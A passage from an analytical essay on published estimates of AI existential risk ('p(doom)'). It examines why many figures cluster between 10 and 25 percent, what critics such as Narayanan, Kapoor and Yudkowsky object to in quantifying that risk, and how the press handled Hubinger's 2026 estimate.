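Some estimates moved further apart. Dalrymple's and Critch's estimates were at most 0.54 apart in log-odds around 2022 and 2023, when both thought doom was likely. Their latest estimates are at least 4.68 apart.

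Alexander's place in the band depends on which event he is asked about. In June 2026 he set out his views in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He considered the first AI systems powerful enough that people could no longer stop them from eliminating humanity, and gave a 20% chance that they would want to do it. If they didn't, he saw a further 30% chance that humanity's potential would be permanently curtailed in some other way, such as by a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. His total for a permanent catastrophe is therefore

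20% + 80% × 30% = 44%

which is well outside the band. The 20% also assumes current efforts on safety. He put it at 50% for a world in which companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged.

### What newspapers repeat

Estimates seem to have gathered between 10 and 25 percent more because famous people's estimates fall in that range than because people changed their estimates. Four of the six famous people whom journalists quote most (Hinton, Bengio, Musk, Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis) are in the range, compared with only four of the other 33 people in the December table. All three people whom Axios named beside Hubinger in September 2026 were also in the range.

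Journalists sometimes choose estimates from outside the middle. A week later, Shendruk printed a table of five people in which only Amodei's entry was wholly inside the 10–25% band. Musk's was 10–30%, Altman's was above zero, Hendrycks's was over 80%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's was over 95%. Someone who saw only her table would probably think opinions varied widely.

Retellings can also move people into the 10–25% range. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "over 10%" correctly but then called it a one in ten chance, which turned a lower bound into an estimate at the bottom of the range. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that industry leaders such as Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned figures of about 10–25%, although compilers list only "above zero" for Altman. The same paper puts Hinton at about 50%, so it places a different set of people in the range than Axios does.

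### How a cluster can form without agreement

Even a small cluster of estimates from well-known people is worth explaining. If these people reached similar numbers independently, that would be some evidence about the risk, but the numbers could also be similar for several other reasons.

Of the 16 single-number entries in the December table, 15 are multiples of five, and the other is Buterin's 12%. Rounding can make opinions look more alike than they are, by turning 8% into 10% or 22% into 20%, but it can't move a 60% estimate into the 10–25% range. Asking for chances in the form "1 in N" would help to show how much of the cluster comes from the percentage scale. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one commenter suggested that people mostly see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as an election result, and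 odds used for long shots, such as winning a lottery. Someone whose 10% reflects a real and considered worry should answer something like "1 in 10" when asked for odds, not "1 in 10,000". An employee of the institute expected experts to do better on this test than the public, because most experts already had considered views.

One in ten may also have become an anchor, a number that people start from and don't adjust enough. Aird worried about this in 2020. People concerned about existential risk had spent years citing an informal 2008 survey, which apparently had only 13 participants, and he thought it had influenced his own choice of career. He expected Ord's new estimates to be cited and to influence people in the same way for perhaps another dozen years. If he was right, people who had read Ord before giving a number should be closer to 10% than people who hadn't, but nobody seems to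 have made that comparison. Ord can't be the whole explanation, because Rohin Shah had already given about 10% in 2019.

The number 10 appears suspiciously often, in 11 of the 39 entries, but it means different things. Ord and Fridman give it as their estimate. For Will MacAskill, Benjamin Mann and the statistician Nate Silver, it is the top of a range. For Amodei, Hinton, Musk, Karnofsky and Jan Leike, it is the bottom of one, and for Hubinger it is a lower bound. These different uses suggest that they did not agree about the risk.

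Some estimates are in the band because people deferred to others. Hinton's and Liam Robins's own reasoning, for example, gave much higher figures. Deference can also create a cluster where there was none. Suppose three colleagues start at 5%, 15% and 40%, and each moves halfway to the group's average of 20%. They are now at 12.5%, 17.5% and 30%. If they do this again, they reach about 16%, 19% and 25%, so all three are in the band even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

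If the cluster comes from deference, people's independent impressions, collected before they see anyone else's answer, should be much more spread out than the published figures. People don't always defer, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offered experts and superforecasters money for persuading one another, and few of them changed their minds. The median expert finished with a 3% probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

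A more cynical explanation is that people choose figures of 10–25% to show concern while still justifying further AI development. Growiec and Prettner point out that the industry leaders who give such figures have not slowed down. But only two of the eight people whose estimates fall in this range, Amodei and Musk, run companies that build advanced AI. Such a motive would be easier to detect if executives also gave figures anonymously, or gave new ones after leaving their companies.

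It is also unclear why 20% should be low enough. Globaia's *How It Could Go* gives 1 in 10,000 a year as the risk of failure that people tolerate for an existing dam. A 10% risk spread evenly over 75 years is about 1 in 700 a year, or 14 times as high. Competition with a less careful rival gives no particular reason to choose a figure between 10% and 25% either. An executive could argue that building a system at a 20% risk is better than letting the rival build it at 30%, but the same argument would justify 60% if the rival's risk were 70%.

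### The case that the agreement is real

The best evidence for real agreement comes from people who explain their numbers. Christiano's 2023 breakdown gave 22% for AI takeover and 46% for an irreversibly damaged future. Three years later, Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gave 20% for AI systems that want to eliminate humanity and implied 44% for any permanent catastrophe. Both pairs of figures are close even though the two men divided the problem differently, which makes a shared preference for round numbers a less likely explanation. But Christiano's takeover figure includes many scenarios that most people survive, and Alexander's figures assume that AI eventually becomes unstoppable. The estimates also aren't independent, since Alexander had published Christiano's earlier estimate on his blog.

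If these two are typical, people's estimates agree on the chance of losing to AI itself, but not on the chance of doom of every kind. Experts in the 2022 tournament also gave very different answers for different events. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that their median was 12% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which is in the band, and 3% for extinction, which is below it.

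Less prominent researchers may also be moving towards the band. Globaia reports that the median estimate among AI researchers rose from 5% in a 2023 survey to 10% in one held in December 2024. The rise is real if the questions and respondents were similar, but 10% is a round number and only the bottom of the band.

People might reach similar figures because most arguments for catastrophe have several steps, and somebody who finds each step slightly more likely than not will get a moderate probability. Three steps at 60% each give 21.6%, and four give 13%. Two people could get these results with entirely different steps in mind, so their agreement would mostly reflect how uncertain they both are. Using the same steps doesn't guarantee agreement either, since reviewers who worked through Joseph Carlsmith's six premises reached a variety of answers.

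Surveyed experts don't seem to share a middle position. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. As Growiec and Prettner summarise the survey, experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. A figure in the band may then come from someone who can't decide between them. If the risk is 1% when the first camp is right and 80% when the second is, a person who thinks the first camp is 80% likely to be right should say

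0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 80% = 16.8%

Such a person could leave the band quickly, in either direction, after being convinced by one side.

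## Objections to these numbers and the replies to them

Some people think nobody should publish a p(doom), including sceptics who consider the danger remote and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is close to certain of catastrophe. Most of their objections concern the level of a figure. But even if a person's figures are consistently too high, they can still show whether that person has become more or less worried.

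### No past cases and no tested theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a 10% forecast should therefore explain the 10% to the public. They argue that a forecaster could justify the number with past cases, a theory or a good track record, but that none of these is available for AI extinction.

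People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as past cases for estimating the risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether anybody will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Nobody has a theoretical model of technical progress and politics comparable to the one for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the risk from huge ones.

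Track records fail for a less obvious reason. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the truth. The other never goes below 1%, and so would call a one-in-a-million danger 1%. If the lowest permitted forecast is ε, they differ on only a share ε of events. On those events their expected scores differ by roughly ε under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The average gap is therefore around ε². Luck in an average of N scores is around √(0.1/N), so the gap stands out only if

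√(0.1/N) < ε²

which makes N of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts when ε is 1%.

Much of that number comes from assuming that the two people forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of their luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. That is far more than anyone is likely to make, so a record of good everyday forecasts still can't show whether someone exaggerates the risk of rare disasters.

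Harford describes a partial solution, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project now involving Philip Tetlock. In it, AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, which may reveal something about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the probability of the largest disaster at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

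Extending a trend from small disasters to extinction is risky. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tried it with a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data span about three orders of magnitude and the calculation adds seven more, so a slight departure from the pattern beyond the data could make the answer 1,000 times smaller. AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, and the systems people fear don't exist yet.

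Estimates made without data can take almost any value. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is below 20 billion and probably above 10,000, but a small probability has no such lower limit. According to titotal, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at anything from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The two ends of that range are about 23 apart in log-odds, so at least some of the experts must be badly wrong.

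### Why people need estimates anyway

The best reply is that policymakers have to make decisions about AI even if they refuse to name a probability, and those decisions imply one. Suppose a halt to AI development would remove the danger completely but do a hundredth as much harm as the catastrophe. Someone who wants to minimize expected harm should support the halt if they put the risk above 1% and oppose it if they put it lower.

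A rough number is sometimes enough to justify acting. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop technology that humanity might not survive. That condition is much easier to meet than a 1% chance of extinction. Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute partly because so much was at stake, though he was still unsure how worried he ought to be.

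Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of reasoning dangerous because multiplying even a small, invented probability by billions of lives seems to justify stopping AI altogether. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk.

That position also depends on an estimate. In a direct reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman asks how much restrictions would increase the risk. A reader of the original essay similarly argued that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a reasonable view about who should have to justify a number, but it doesn't answer Hickman's question.

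They also doubt that changes mean much, because they think so little evidence bears on AI extinction that people mostly keep the opinions they had when they entered the field. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, thinks changes are among the most useful things forecasts provide. The Metaculus crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. By contrast, Foreign Policy had written in December that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and Al Jazeera published an article on 9 February arguing that Russia would not invade.

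This is good evidence that changes in forecasts can be informative, but the conditions were much better than they are for p(doom). A hundred people were answering one precise question, new evidence arrived every week, and everybody soon learned the answer.

Hickman also imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. If AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day, the sceptic might go to one in a thousand and the worried person to 10.2%. The sceptic's estimate rises by a larger factor because they had given such an attack only a 1% chance, while the worried person had given it 80%.

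The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to today's probability, which is ten times the sceptic's total of one in a million. Hickman calls the change tenfold, but it is a thousandfold, and by Joseph Carlsmith's rule the sceptic should expect an event with a 1% chance to raise the probability at most a hundredfold. The error supports Hickman's case for using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had gone from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

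A lack of data therefore makes both the probabilities themselves and the changes in them less reliable, though it affects the changes less. A revision shows how a person weighed something new, which could be a weak argument or a different method. Robins, for example, attributes most of the rise in his figure to a new way of combining his opinion with other people's.

### The reaction to Hubinger's statement

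When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted his figure of more than 10% in September 2026, most responses were about whether he should have said it. Axios reported that people widely saw the post as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing. The computer scientist Cal Newport treated it as a threat in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*. Others supported Hubinger, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

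Anthropic was in an awkward position whatever its staff said. As Axios pointed out, a company that warns of catastrophe while spending heavily to speed up AI development sounds like it is either being hypocritical or advertising.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) made the most direct case against stating the risk as a percentage. Gold argued that most people assume a figure from the head of alignment science is an expert estimate. Expert estimates come from fields with observations and a record of successful predictions. During the Covid pandemic, for example, epidemiologists had infected populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, so in Gold's view people give the number more authority than the evidence supports.

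He added that Hubinger had graduated only in 2019. This point is weaker, because a longer career wouldn't help if nobody has relevant data. Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and still calls such estimates wild guesses.

Gold wanted people to keep warning about AI, but without made-up probabilities. He built on a post by the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who had called it irresponsible for technologists to spread that sort of fear. Shendruk also objected to the number, calling it "a hunch with a percent sign". She argued that readers have to trust the speaker's reputation because there is no method to check, and that averaging many experts' hunches produces only another hunch.

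Removing the percentage probably wouldn't have prevented the alarm. Jacob Coxon wrote in his widely read resignation post that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. In 2024, the blogger Isaac King had recommended almost exactly that phrase as a substitute for probabilities in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. He thought probabilities sounded strange to most people and made the warning easier to dismiss. A warning without a number would also have carried the authority of Hubinger's position as head of alignment science. "AI could kill all humans" is frightening from someone in that position, and it is compatible with a probability of one in a million or 90%.

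Critics can at least compare a published probability with other probabilities. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Pinker (2026) criticized Scott Alexander's estimates, pointing out that they put the chance of extinction by AI above the betting odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He also complained that Alexander hadn't given a date. Both challenges are fair, and Pinker couldn't have made the comparison with Rubio if Alexander had only said that he was worried.

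Pinker gave Alexander's estimate as between one in five and one in three. The higher figure comes from a 2023 post and the lower one from a 2026 post, so the range reflects a fall of 0.68 in log-odds between the two posts rather than uncertainty in a single estimate.

Numbers aren't always clearer than words. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15%, she presented it as the view of a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they would want a figure about a thousand times lower, around 0.015%, before using that label. But numbers also help, because two people who both said "I'm fairly optimistic" might never have discovered that they disagreed.

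Speakers can reduce a number's false authority by saying where it comes from. Christiano, for example, wrote that his figures expressed subjective beliefs and didn't come from a precise model. People who repeat a figure usually leave out such warnings, so the warnings mainly help readers who go back to the original.

### A deadline that moved

A figure can change as people repeat it. For anyone tracking revisions, this is a greater danger than listeners mistaking a guess for a measurement, because that mistake doesn't change what the speaker believes.

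Shendruk may have confused Hubinger's ten-year deadline with Coxon's when she gave it as 2030. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which means around 2030. Both posts contained the word "decade" and appeared in the same news stories.

The error in the deadline is large enough to look like a change of mind. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% probability within ten years corresponds to about 4.4% by the end of 2030. A reader who applied the 10% to the end of 2030 would therefore overestimate Hubinger's probability for that date by 0.87 in log-odds, which is more than the smallest rise consistent with Carlsmith's revision.

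Briefly's *Shut It Down* also confused the two men by calling Hubinger a former Anthropic researcher. Coxon had left the company, but Hubinger still worked there. The mistake affects how people judge Hubinger's motives, since a former employee risks less by criticising the company and has less reason to promote its products.

Some outlets kept more of the context. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reported that the researcher thought the risk from existing models was low but worried about AI that might soon improve itself.

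### One number for two questions

Yudkowsky spent two decades telling people at parties to stop trading guesses about when advanced AI would arrive, and he thinks people now trade p(doom) figures in the same way. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his objections. The most important is that the probability of doom depends on what people do about it, so a single figure mixes a forecast about technology with one about human behaviour. He also argues that people with the same number can have completely different ideas of how the world works, and that most people lack the training to give a meaningful number.

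The campaign page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a single probability "defeatist". One person may have a high p(doom) because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. If everybody mistakes the second opinion for the first, they may give up on preventing a catastrophe they could have avoided.

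Here is how two such people might arrive at the same 60%, if both think a treaty to stop dangerous AI is only 10% likely:

| Opinion | Risk with a treaty | Risk without one | Overall, treaty 10% likely | Overall, treaty 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can't prevent it | 55% | 60.6% | 60% | 57.8% |
| People can prevent it but probably won't | 5% | 66.1% | 60% | 35.6% |

Two people might both put the probability of catastrophe at 60%. If negotiations then go well and both raise the chance of a treaty to 50%, one's estimate might fall by about two percentage points and the other's by about 24. The change is more informative than the level here because it shows how much each person thinks a treaty would reduce the risk. But readers can infer this only if both people explain what they changed, since a fall of 24 points could also come from good news about alignment.

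Yudkowsky seems to trust changes in probability more than absolute estimates. When a critic suggested that his 2022 essay on dying with dignity had encouraged people to trade p(doom) figures, he replied that the essay was about fighting for changes in log-odds and that he had never tried to give an absolute number in it.

He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. They would have to describe a mechanism, but the question is hard to answer without bringing a probability back. A commenter asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Another compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France within 50 years. A third said that people who work on preventing takeovers need rough probabilities under different conditions to choose what to work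 on.

One compromise is to give two figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests one for the probability of catastrophe if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques, and another for the overall probability. One reply was that developers won't be using present techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first figure could greatly exaggerate the danger, and that listeners would confuse the two figures anyway.

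A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a deeper problem with asking what happens if nobody acts. An asteroid on course for Earth will hit if nobody acts. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a working product, so there is no natural version of the world in which nobody does anything about safety.

King wants people to drop the term and name the event they mean. Otherwise, two people who expect the same future can seem to disagree because only one of them counts losing control as doom. *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people can also give the same number when one fears mass death and the other fears a slow loss of control in which everyone lives well. These dangers probably need different remedies.

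Even careful wording leaves some ambiguity. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* describes a 2021 survey in which Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because of too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems didn't do what their users intended. Of the 44 who answered, one gave 50% for the second question but thought about 15% was right under a narrower reading. Another couldn't tell whether the question covered a wonderful future that could have been better still, and tried to compromise between the two readings. Many said their answers were uncertain or unstable.

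One person's probability was 50% on one reading of a sentence and 15% on another, a gap of 1.73 in log-odds. If an interviewer asks somebody the same vague question two years apart, a change of that size could easily occur without any change in belief. Specifying the event each time solves much of this problem, both for single estimates and for changes between them.

### Figures as badges

Yudkowsky also complains that people use p(doom) as "some sort of weird astrological sign". Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that giving a high figure has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. King thinks both sides do this, since worried people celebrate when somebody powerful uses their term, and their opponents use it to mock them. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, refuses to give a number because he isn't confident in one and thinks that routinely asking for such numbers makes them seem more important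 than they are.

None of these critics measured how much signalling affects the figures. The evidence that people adjust their answers for an audience is better, although it comes from personal accounts. The Washington Times quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but tell colleagues that they are afraid. If he is right, some of the probabilities that people at AI companies give in public understate what they believe.

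In the discussion of Bensinger's survey, one participant said that after talking to people who might find high probabilities off-putting, he noticed he had unintentionally given lower chances than usual of transformative AI arriving within ten years. He had also felt uneasy about answering an earlier survey honestly, even though he thought it was anonymous, because he was giving 65% to things he expected respected colleagues to put at 10%.

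If many people do this, anonymous answers should be higher than public ones. The answers to Bensinger's anonymous survey were fairly high, with medians of 20% and 30%. But earlier anonymous surveys produced lower answers, and the 75 people in another survey from about the same time gave a median of 10%, even though the question also covered misuse. Employees of Bensinger's institute, who tend to be very worried, were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. The other survey also offered 14 possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

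Bensinger's results don't suggest a great deal of hidden alarm either. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at several leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. Some may even have given inflated estimates because they knew Bensinger was worried.

People may also give a higher number because they want to sound modest. titotal imagines asking a friend who knows little about volcanoes whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have an enormous eruption in the next 50 years. The friend feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Someone who knows little about AI might say 5% for the same reason, without intending to join a group.

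A figure that is partly a signal can still be useful. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that most people have never heard the arguments about AI and don't know how worried people in the field are. An honest answer gives them some idea of that worry, and asking "why?" can start a better conversation. This defence depends on honesty, so it is weakest for people who adjust their answer to suit the listener.

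Constant shading, like a constant financial bias, doesn't affect changes in log-odds, but a new audience can create a false change. If a researcher who privately believes 50% throughout says 20% while working for an AI company and 50% after resigning, the published figures rise by 1.39 in log-odds. Anyone comparing figures from before and after a new job should therefore look for reasons for the change that would also have made sense in the old job.

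Signalling explains some changes better than others. People who want to fit in should move towards the probabilities their friends and colleagues give. After years of work on containing dangerous AI, David Dalrymple lowered his probability from between 70% and 80% to under 5%, which is hard to explain as loyalty to other worried researchers. He could have been signalling to a different group, but his detailed account of what he got wrong makes a real change of mind more likely.
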